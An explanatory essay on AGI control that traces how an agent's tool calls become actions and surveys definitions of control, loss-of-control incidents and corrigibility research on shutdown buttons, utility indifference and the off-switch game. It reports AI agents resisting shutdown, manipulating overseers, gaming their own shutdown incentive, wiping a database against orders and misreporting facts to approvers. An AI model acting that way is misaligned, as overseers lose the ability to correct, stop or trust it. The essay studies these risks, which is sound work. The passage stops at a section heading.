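# AGI control: what it would mean to control artificial general intelligence at the point of action

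## How an AI system comes to act, and what "AGI control" has meant

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work people do, across fields. AGI control is the problem of keeping such a system under human direction. Writers on AI have used the phrase to mean shaping the system's aims, deciding which of its actions may take effect, or making sure that particular people keep authority over it. A developer could achieve one of these without the others, for example by building a system that has good aims but that no one can stop when it makes a mistake.

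Each meaning of "AGI control" concerns what a system does, but a language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file or pay an invoice on its own. Tracing one piece of its output to its effect on the world shows where people can intervene.

### From text to event

Suppose a company asks an AI system to cut its data storage bill. The system finds that one old database accounts for much of the cost and proposes to delete it. Nobody has changed the database for two years, but people may still read it. For example, the finance department might consult it once a quarter and have last done so ten weeks ago.

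Such a system is an agent, an AI model that developers have connected to tools and that pursues a task over many steps. The harness is the software between the model and the tools. It passes the model information and carries out its requests. According to *SkVM* (2026), the agent has no direct contact with the outside world; the harness registers the tools and dispatches every call to them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that the term "harness" has spread without a single definition. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) proposes one with four conditions: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of the text the model receives; and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. The last condition seems stricter than ordinary usage, since a loop with no limits can run tools just as well.

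Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out much the same loop for its customers in *How tool use works*. In the storage case it would run like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. This contains the company's request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools, with the form that each tool's input must take. One tool might list databases and their costs, and another might delete them.
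2. The harness sends the prompt to the model. The model's software turns the text into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or parts of words, and generates new tokens that become text again.
3. The output is either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request for some operation. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, a tool call has an identifier, the name of a tool and an input.
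4. The harness reads the tool call, runs the operation and adds the result to the record of the conversation.
5. The harness sends the lengthened record back to the model, whose next output can now depend on what came back. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

After a few rounds, the model outputs a tool call that names the deletion tool and the old database. The database is still untouched, because other code has to carry out the request. As Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." If the company had not supplied a deletion tool, the same text would have had no effect.

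A sentence advising the company to delete the database and a request to delete it are both text, generated by the same process. They differ in what the receiving software does with them. An agent's output therefore includes more than its closing message, and Bolin points out that a programming agent's main product is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine. In the storage case, the agent might report in its closing message that it removed one unused database and cut the bill by a third. It writes that report after the deletion, and it could be wrong about whether the database was unused.

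### The point of action

The point of action is the moment after an agent proposes an action and before the action takes effect. It falls between the third and fourth steps of the loop above. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at a Chinese security company, defines a close equivalent. Its "execution boundary" is the last point at which something can still deny a proposed action before the action has an effect outside the system.

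Whoever builds the harness decides whether anything checks a proposed action at that point. Anthropic supplies developers with a ready-made loop that runs each tool as soon as the model calls it. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* advises developers who want human approval to write the loop by hand instead. A developer could install an action check at the point of action, which is a component outside the model that allows, blocks or refers a proposed action.

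Whether the company can install a check also depends on whose computers run the tool. Most tools run in the company's code, which can hold a request for as long as the company likes. A few, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and the operation has usually finished before the company's software receives any record of it. For those tools, the company depends on whatever checks Anthropic applies.

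Another difficulty is that a check on the deletion tool protects the old database only if there is no other way to delete it. Codex's prompt describes what the agent may do and when it should ask permission, and Codex separately confines commands to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine. Software enforces the sandbox, whereas the description is only more text for the model. But Bolin notes that the sandbox applies only to the command tool that Codex provides, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Wu and colleagues make the more general point that whether every route to an effect passes through the boundary depends on how people deploy the system, and a specification cannot guarantee it.

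A request passes through several stages before it becomes a concrete operation, and by then both the operation and the circumstances can differ from what anyone had in mind at the start. Suppose a manager approves "removing unused storage" on Monday. On Tuesday the agent's tool call names a particular database, which the manager never considered, and on Wednesday the finance department begins its quarterly work. The manager's approval covered neither the database nor the new circumstances. Wu and colleagues would attach permission to one fully specified action and check it again at the moment of use. This seems roughly right, but it adds work. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and the deletion would be only one of them.

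Some mistakes at this point are easier to undo than others. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that an agent system save enough of the existing state before any destructive action to restore it afterwards, but acknowledges that this cannot be relied on for effects outside the system, such as an email already sent. The company could keep a copy of the database for a few months, though it would save less money. The copy would restore the records, but it would not recall a tax return that the finance department had filed in the meantime with figures missing.

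### From Turing to "AGI control"

The worry about control is much older than the tools. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and, at some stage, to take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in *Science* in 1960 that if people start a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with, because it acts too fast or too irrevocably, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His warning includes two kinds of control, interfering while the machine acts and giving it the right purpose beforehand, and treats the second as most urgent where the first fails.

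I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this difficulty the "control problem". He divided the possible solutions into those that limit what a system can do and those that shape its goals, and the term has covered both since then.

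Later authors who put "AGI" and "control" in a title took up different parts of it. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, used "control" for the question of who ends up with power over the world. A single AGI might seize that power through technological breakthroughs, or several misaligned systems might gradually gain more influence than people and the aligned systems together. In Ngo's account, which of these happens, if either does, depends partly on how fast AI develops and how well people coordinate politically and economically.

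*Solving the whole AGI control problem, version 0.0001* (Byrnes, 2021) uses "AGI control" in a sense much closer to psychology. The post is mostly about how to give an AGI the right motivation. Byrnes called it a "brain-dump" and later wrote that a subsequent series superseded or better explained most of it. One of his ideas does concern the point of action. When a plan sets an AGI's motivations against one another, the system should drop the plan, or pause while a programmer investigates. But only a conflict inside the system triggers these responses, so it would not pause if its motivations all favoured deleting the database.

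In October 2021 Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presented the paper "AGI Control Theory" at a conference on AGI. He distinguishes several kinds of control. His main question, there and in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, is whether people can control an AGI at all, which comes before any of the proposals for how to do it.

Because "control" has been used in so many ways, some writers have tried to define it more narrowly. *Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"* (2023), a forum post, reserves "control" for tools that don't change how a system makes decisions, such as monitoring, resource limits and a kill switch, and uses "alignment" for whatever does. By these definitions, a system can be aligned without being controlled. The post predicts that outside tools will become useless when systems far surpass people, so aligned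 systems that nobody controls may be the best remaining outcome. In technical safety research, "AI control" has come to refer even more narrowly to getting useful work from AI systems that may be misbehaving.

### Control as control of execution

The newest of these definitions places the whole problem at the point of action. The LERA Institute's *Standards Initiative* defines AGI control as "control at the point where intelligent outputs may cross into execution." The institute is a small body that promotes the ideas of its founder, Linda Liu. LERA stands for Linda Energy Reliability Architecture, which the institute traces to Liu's years of work on energy systems through a battery company, Winston Battery.

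The LERA Institute's *AGI Control* page starts from the fair observation that a model can appear aligned in conversation and still produce a plan that nobody should carry out, given who has authority and what is at stake. Being able to produce an action doesn't give a model permission to take it, and the institute wants that permission to come from outside the model.

Liu (2026) gives a fuller account in *LERA*. She describes present systems as "Default-Execute", meaning that an action goes ahead unless something interrupts it. She would reverse this to "Default-Block", so that an action with serious consequences stays impossible until a separate layer has judged that it may proceed and a gate has accepted that judgment. She compares this to a circuit breaker, which passes no current until someone closes it. In the storage case, if the manager didn't reply, a harness that runs every tool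 call automatically would delete the database, whereas under Default-Block the company would keep it and pay for another month of storage.

A companion paper, *Establishing Structural Execution Boundaries for Irreversible AI Actions* (2026), states the rule in logical form. Each constraint on an action is either satisfied or violated, and the action may proceed only if all of them are satisfied (c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ). No benefit can make up for a violation, so if one constraint on the deletion were that no working service reads the database, no saving could justify an exception. But someone still has to find out whether any service reads it, which was the doubtful fact from the beginning. Liu deliberately treats the quality of that judgment as a separate problem, because LERA concerns whether judgment has authority over execution.

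To address the objection that blocking by default would make everything slow, LERA Institute's *FAQ* grades situations from L0, where people can easily undo an error, to L3, where they cannot, and allows lighter and faster treatment for the milder cases. Presumably, listing the company's databases would fall near L0 and deleting one that has no copy would fall near L3. It is less clear who does the judging. The institute insists on human judgment in its public pages, whereas Liu declines to prescribe who or what performs it and calls this a choice for governance. She does hold that responsibility for irreversible consequences currently rests with people and their institutions.

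All of this is still a proposal. LERA Institute's *Research* page describes the institute's materials as conceptual, theoretical and standards-oriented. Neither that page nor Liu's founding paper reports a test of the architecture. The institute also says it has no authority to certify systems or set standards. When Liu calls the gate "non-bypassable", she is stating a requirement for builders to meet, and the coverage problem that Wu and colleagues describe applies fully to the gate.

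The claims vary in strength as well. Winston Battery's *LERA Architecture* presents execution control as a missing layer beside alignment research and law, and says that it does not guarantee correct judgment. That modest claim fits the agent loop, which has a gap between request and effect where a separate decision can be made. The institute makes a stronger claim in its FAQ, that without execution control an AGI "is not truly controlled." That may be true, but execution control may not be enough, because the agent can influence the person at the gate through what it writes. If it wrongly reports that nobody has read the database for a year, and the manager believes this and approves the deletion, the gate opens as Liu designed it to.

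## Definitions of control over a general-purpose system

Suppose the manager approves the deletion because of the agent's mistaken report, and the company has kept no copy of the database. A week later the finance department cannot find the records it needs for a tax return. The agent's stop button worked the whole time, but nobody saw a reason to press it. Published definitions of control differ on whether the company had control of its agent.

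### Four ways to follow an order

Yampolskiy collects a few dozen earlier definitions of the control problem and condenses them into one question: how can people gain from an intelligence greater than their own and still keep control of it safely? To show what being in control might involve, he imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. He names four kinds of control after the ways the car could respond:

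- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway, because it takes the order almost literally.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the nearest rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It takes the passenger to a gym because it calculates that a workout would do them good.

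If an agent under explicit control is told to cut the storage bill, it might delete whatever costs most, even a database that customers are using. Under implicit control, it would not delete anything in active use. Under aligned control, it would also consider that the company wants to keep its tax records, and might ask the finance department first. Under delegated control, it might move all the company's data to a cheaper supplier without being asked. The agent in the example is hard to classify because its mistake was about a fact, and an agent that interpreted the company's wishes perfectly could have made the same deletion from the same faulty information.

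Yampolskiy finds both ends of the range unacceptable. People sometimes give contradictory or malicious orders, so a system that follows orders exactly will sometimes do harm. A system that decides everything itself may treat people well, but people are no longer in charge. He concludes that people cannot have both control and safety. He is considering the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. The conclusion seems too quick for ordinary agents, because a company can use an agent that interprets orders sensibly and still make it ask before deleting anything.

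*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) builds its definition on implicit and aligned control, and renames the latter "intention-based" to avoid confusion with alignment in general. Under this definition, loss of control occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. One bad deletion at one company would not qualify unless it showed that the model's developer could no longer reliably predict or steer such behaviour in general. Specifying developers matters because when one party has control, another may not. Yampolskiy remarks, for example, that if you let a random user control an AI, you are not controlling it.

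### Setting goals and achieving them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that writers on the subject rarely define the control that people stand to lose. Those writers usually mean control of the AI itself, but Chin and colleagues start with what people want to do. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and a lottery winner didn't control the draw, because they couldn't win reliably.

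A person, a company or even a loose research community can be in control in this sense. Each needs a "system" for reaching its goals, and that system can include people as well as machines. For the company in the example, the system includes the agent, the manager and the finance department.

Chin and colleagues give four requirements. The first is the ability to set goals and to change them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. If the agent found no unused storage, for example, someone would have to decide whether to look for savings elsewhere or accept the bill.

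Control also requires a working loop in which the system senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again. A thermostat does this with room temperature. In the storage case, the deciding and intervening worked, but the sensing failed. The agent's report missed the finance department's quarterly visits, so the manager made a reasonable decision on incomplete information.

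Requisite variety, a term from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, means that a system has enough capacity to meet the disturbances from its surroundings. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that checks the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it will do in practice, since someone may have set a powerful heater never to run at full power. The company had no copy of the database, so it had no capacity to recover from a wrong deletion. Backup software would not have helped if nobody had switched it on.

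The remaining requirement is that the goals of a system's parts are compatible. A delivery company controls its trucks through its drivers, by setting routes and offering bonuses, and this works as long as the drivers also want the parcels to arrive on time. Drivers can have unrelated goals, such as learning the guitar, if they pursue them after work. In the storage case, the agent's goal of a lower bill conflicted with the finance department's goal of an accurate tax return over a database that both goals involved.

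These requirements can conflict. An agent with more freedom has more ways to deal with surprises, but also more ways to work against the company. If the company forbade it to delete anything, the finance department's records would be safe from deletion, but the agent would lose one of its main ways to cut the bill.

Chin and colleagues express control as a function f(g, s), where g is a goal and s is a system for achieving it. The value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it, and "no" otherwise. Someone is in control of a goal g if they have a system s available for which f(g, s) = yes. Before the deletion, the company was in control of filing an accurate tax return, because the finance department and its database formed such a system. Afterwards it may have had no such system, though it was still in control of lowering its storage bill, which it did.

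Chin and colleagues hold that nobody has absolute control, because goals can fail, control loops can break and no system can handle every disturbance. Control also does not require commanding every part of a system. For example, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep.

The definition is very broad, partly because Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". A bakery whose flour supplier is unreliable would have lost some control. They accept this, and say that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. The breadth also lets them describe harms that definitions centred on the AI would miss. For example, if people flood the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, the courts lose some of their ability to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system has gained control of anything. But a company deciding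 whether it can safely switch on an agent would need a narrower test.

### Keeping hold of a running system

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, propose a test of that kind. They consider an AI system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it with explicit signals while it runs, and if it remains useful when nobody sends one. Without the last condition, a system that did nothing would pass. In the storage case, the manager should be able to halt the agent, cancel its decision to delete the old database, send it to look for duplicate files instead, or forbid it to touch anything belonging to the finance department.

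Li and colleagues break control down into five properties. Authority means that higher-priority instructions prevail over the agent's task. Interruptibility means that the agent's work stops and does not continue through another tool or another agent; a polite refusal is not enough. Runtime enforceability means that something can block a forbidden action, whereas training only makes the action less likely. Persistence means that a restriction still holds days later, after hundreds of tool calls. Auditability means that the system keeps records that let people work out later who stopped what, and why.

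The agent in the example may have had all five. Its stop button worked, and the deletion went ahead because the manager had approved it. Li and colleagues would therefore have no reason to call it uncontrollable.

They distinguish controllability from alignment, which shapes what a system does by default. One objection is that a sufficiently aligned system would defer to people of its own accord. Uuk and colleagues come close to this view when they say that a system which robustly pursues its developers' aims will remain controllable. They call such alignment sufficient for control but not necessary, since other safety measures might control an unaligned system. Li and colleagues reply that people need control most when alignment is imperfect, uncertain or under strain. This seems right in practice. Even if perfect alignment would ensure control, a company that cannot tell whether its agent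 is perfectly aligned still needs a way to stop it. The benchmark from Li and colleagues also suggests that current agents often carry on despite explicit restrictions.

They concede that a badly designed control layer could block harmless work or keep asking people to intervene. They also leave open who should have the authority to interrupt or override an agent, which is a problem when the manager wants the database deleted and the head of finance wants it kept. Philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" go further and require that someone can identify a responsible person.

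### Control of the system and control of outcomes

People can control a system without controlling the outcome. In the storage case, the manager could have stopped the agent at any moment, but the company still lost its records. Chin and colleagues make the same point with the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose the agent ignores the stop button and deletes the database against the manager's orders, but separate software copies all the company's data every night to a place the agent cannot reach, and the staff can restore any database within an hour. This agent is not controllable by the definition of Li and colleagues. The company is still in control of keeping its records and filing an accurate return, because it can reliably do both whatever the agent deletes. If there were no copies and the agent happened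 to delete only files that nobody wanted, the outcome would be just as good, but the company would not be in control because it could not count on that outcome.

Chin and colleagues want their framework to show how humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. This is realistic for the storage agent, since copies are cheap and the damage is local. It becomes less realistic as an agent gains access to more things. If the agent could also reach the copies, send payments or email customers, the company could protect far fewer outcomes without controlling the agent. Control of outcomes would then depend mostly on control of the system, though the two remain different in principle.

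### Control before the fact and oversight after it

The manager approved the deletion beforehand, but the company might instead have reviewed the agent's work at the end of each month. Laws and standards often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably for such arrangements. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish them by timing and level. Control consists of technical or human operational measures that people put in place beforehand or apply while the system runs to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or at the level of management and policy, and is meant to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid them next time.

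Oversight can help prevent harm only if it leads to control. An alarm that flags unusual deletions protects nothing unless someone can halt them. Manheim and Homewood classify red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail before its release, as oversight. If it reveals a fault, someone still has to add a control that deals with it.

By these definitions, the manager's approval was a weak form of control. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve decisions a computer has already made may provide only a "veneer" of human oversight. The manager knew nothing about the database except what the agent had reported. A fixed rule, such as a ban on deleting anything opened in the past year, might have worked better. But someone has to anticipate the situations such a rule must cover, which is much easier for a fuel pump than for a general-purpose agent.

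The monthly review would have been oversight. Its value would have depended on whether the reviewer could spot the mistake and whether the company could undo it. Banks can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment after they discover it, but the company could not restore a database that it had never copied. The review might still have prevented a second mistake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents, describing a question asked after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control."

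The boundary between control and oversight depends partly on what counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. If the inspector counts as part of the line, the factory has control over what it ships, but if the line is a separate system, the inspector is overseeing it after the fact. They say that choosing between these descriptions is partly a management decision. For the storage company, it would be more useful to establish whether the person who checks can act before the database is gone.

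### Degrees of lost control

Most writers on AI risk would not say that the company had lost control in the sense that worries them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, applies "loss of control" to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition's phrase was "no clear path to regaining control", which left it uncertain whether an extremely costly recovery would count. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its incident response plan on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It adds that humanity might survive even if recovery were impossible, but would face a worse future indefinitely.

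The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also divided loss of control into active and passive. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or face competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee effectively. The storage agent didn't resist anyone, but if it made so many requests that the manager approved them all unread, the company would have taken a small step towards passive loss of control.

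*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that some writers separate intentional from unintentional loss of control, since a person could deliberately set a system to escape it. The paper also lists "control inversion", in which an AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it. The idea comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who names five properties that real control would need.

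Definitions also differ on whether small failures count as loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and accepts that a chatbot that gets around one of its restrictions is technically an example. The paper also quotes a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, under which a system must depart so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent unwanted outcomes or return it to a safe state. The storage agent's deletion probably doesn't meet this definition, because the manager had authorised it.

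Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, try to bring order to this by distinguishing three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction.

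To draw the boundaries, Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion. They set the lower limit of bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four ended in extinction. None did little enough damage to count as a deviation, so they conclude that deviations are not really loss of control.

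They apply this to a real incident much like the storage case, in which a coding agent wiped a production database although its user had explicitly told it not to make changes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, covers the incident. Stix and colleagues prefer a narrower reading because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, one with a significant impact on the European market. They class the incident as a deviation. The storage company's loss would also be a deviation, but a milder one, since its agent had permission.

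Stix and colleagues rate the severity of a harm separately from its persistence, by which they mean how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it is unfolding. Persistence does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards. The database deletion was over in a moment and led to no further deletions, so it had low persistence and counts as easy to contain, even though nobody could recover the records.

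We cannot tell from their measurements how much this distinction matters, because they used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence. They acknowledge that the two are not always equivalent. In effect, their graph ranks the scenarios by cost alone, so the $1.4 billion boundary is rather sensitive to how one counts the damage. One company's missing tax records would fall far below it. But if thousands of companies used the same agent and it made the same mistake in each, the combined damage might cross the boundary, even if every company could have stopped its own copy in time.

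## The view that control comes from what the system wants

The storage company's safeguards, such as the stop button and the manager's approval, are all outside its agent. Some researchers expect such safeguards to fail against a sufficiently capable system unless the system wants people to be able to correct it. On this view, developers keep control of an AGI mainly by giving it the right motives before anyone needs the button.

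### Why outside restraints may not last

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which two researchers used a process modelled on evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the resulting designs produced the required signal by using the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. Soares and colleagues expect generally intelligent systems to find far more unintended solutions.

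The storage company could run into the same problem. If it took away the deletion tool, the agent might shorten how long the company keeps old files, and the database would expire on schedule. The company could forbid that too, but a more capable agent would consider more options than the people who write the rules.

Soares and colleagues compare this to a toaster that burns bread. A sensible designer would fix the heating coil rather than add a refrigerating element to counteract it. They would rather build a system that never looks for ways around its programmers than rely on one failing to find them. For the same reason, they doubt that penalties for deception would work. An agent that could gain from misleading people would look for ways to influence them that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover.

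This suggests that outside restraints become less reliable as a system's abilities grow, not that they are useless. A wish to be corrected, if it were stable, would not weaken in the same way, because the system would use its abilities to keep the restraints working.

### Why most goals favour staying on

But such a wish conflicts with most other goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine sent to fetch coffee, which will fail if someone switches it off on the way. The machine has a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't fear death. The storage agent likewise can't lower the bill after someone has stopped it. Soares and colleagues add that an agent has a similar reason to keep its present goals, since it is less likely to achieve them if programmers give it different ones. This holds even if the agent knows that the programmers made a mistake.

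Good intentions may not remove an agent's incentive to keep people from overriding it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that cares about human welfare, regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. Such an agent would have no reason to harm people, but it would have a reason to make them less likely to override it, and it could do this without making anyone worse off. Clark exempts agents that are unsure of their objectives and leaves open how strong the incentive would be.

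In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, more patient agents will sacrifice more.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) argues that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation if it is equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that fit its behaviour in training. These functions, which assign values to situations, can disagree about a situation that is new to the agent. Suppose one of them makes shutting down the best choice there. Swapping the value of being shut down with the value of another state that the agent can return to repeatedly gives a second reward function.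 Under this one, a patient enough agent does better by staying on, because it can collect the larger reward again and again. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has at least one counterpart that doesn't, and more if there are more such states.

Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption of equal likelihood in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it never encountered one in training. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests will probably honour new ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values is little evidence of how a particular agent will behave.

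These objections seem fair. The theorems describe a space of possible goals, and training does not pick from that space at random. Thorstad also points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and that these could outweigh its reason to stay switched on. But this makes safety depend on what the agent wants, which is what Soares and colleagues argued for.

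### Corrigibility and the trouble with indifference

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. They give four minimum requirements:

- The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
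- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates new systems.

Corrigibility requires more than a working stop button. If the storage agent were corrigible and noticed that someone had accidentally disconnected the button, it would report the problem. It would also make sure that any program it wrote to move files overnight stopped when the agent did.

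Soares and colleagues study a small part of the task, the shutdown problem, to see whether anyone could specify such an agent. Their agent chooses the action it expects to score highest on a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. One function, U_N, scores the agent's normal work. Another, U_S, applies if someone presses the shutdown button and rewards shutting down.

The relative size of the scores causes trouble immediately. Suppose the storage agent expects 10 points for finishing its work and would get 2 for shutting down. It then has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If shutting down earns 50 points, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. The obvious remedy is to make the two outcomes equally attractive, and to keep them equal as circumstances change. The technique, utility indifference, adds a correction f to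 the shutdown score after each possible first action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed; a] − E[U_S | button pressed; a]

Here E means the average the agent expects. The correction adds the score the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up any of its expected score for normal work to make a press more or less likely.

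The agent still isn't corrigible. Because the correction makes up for anything the agent loses in the shutdown case, it has no incentive to make sure shutdown works properly. If it were writing software to run heavy machinery, it would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey the shutdown button too.

The agent can also raise its expected score by pressing the shutdown button itself. Soares and colleagues imagine that it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches. But suppose it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button now stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. After tails, the correction gives the agent 10 as well, so it gets 10 however the coin lands.

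Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but they considered the first failure harder to repair. They also doubted that "shut down" is easy to define for a system that has already changed things in the world. If the storage agent has moved half of a customer's files when the manager presses the button, stopping at once could leave the files unusable, but tidying up would require the agent to keep running. They concluded that nobody had a solution that met all their requirements.

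### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the idea that a system can learn from a person's decision to switch it off. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the human decide whether to allow it.

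Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Without the human, the robot would act if this average were positive and switch itself off if it were negative, so its best choice is worth max(E[U], 0). A perfect judge would allow the action when U is positive and stop it when U is negative. Deferring to that judge is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)]. In every possible case, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages:

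E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So the robot never loses by deferring to a perfect judge, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action would turn out well or badly.

Suppose the storage agent believes that deleting the old database would gain the company 10 with probability 0.9 and lose it 60 with probability 0.1. Acting alone is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3. A perfect judge would allow the deletion if it is good and block it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The difference of 6 is the expected loss the judge prevents.

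Real managers make mistakes. If the manager blocks a good deletion with probability e and allows a bad one with the same probability, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 60 × e = 9 − 15e

This falls to 3 when e reaches 0.4. If the manager errs more often than that, an agent that cares only about the company's interests does better by acting alone.

The threshold depends heavily on how sure the agent is. If it is 99% sure that the deletion is good, acting alone is worth 9.3 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.5e. Deferring is then worse than acting alone if the manager errs more than about 6% of the time. An agent that was certain the deletion was good would do worse by deferring to anyone who ever blocked a good deletion.

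It also matters what kind of mistakes the manager makes. A manager who approves everything the agent proposes, because the agent's report is all there is to go on, adds nothing. Deferring to that manager is worth 3, the same as acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, which makes deferring more attractive. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of deferring over its best alternative:

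Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the action's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if it were overruled at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making the robot more uncertain makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that the human is the robot's only source of information in the game. If it had others, it might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere, and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model and finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch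 alone only if it is uncertain.

Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent can be uncertain about how to reach its goal when the programmers' mistake is in the goal itself. They imagine an agent programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and study the question carefully, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

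Thorstad is more optimistic, and uses the off-switch game to answer Thornley's theorem. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it but drops it when told to. An AI system could similarly prefer to stay on until someone asks it to stop, because an urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful. For this to work, the system has to care about the harm and believe the person. Thorstad thinks those who predict catastrophe should have to show that a system would lack such concern even after emphatic warnings.

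### Agents that do not mind when they stop

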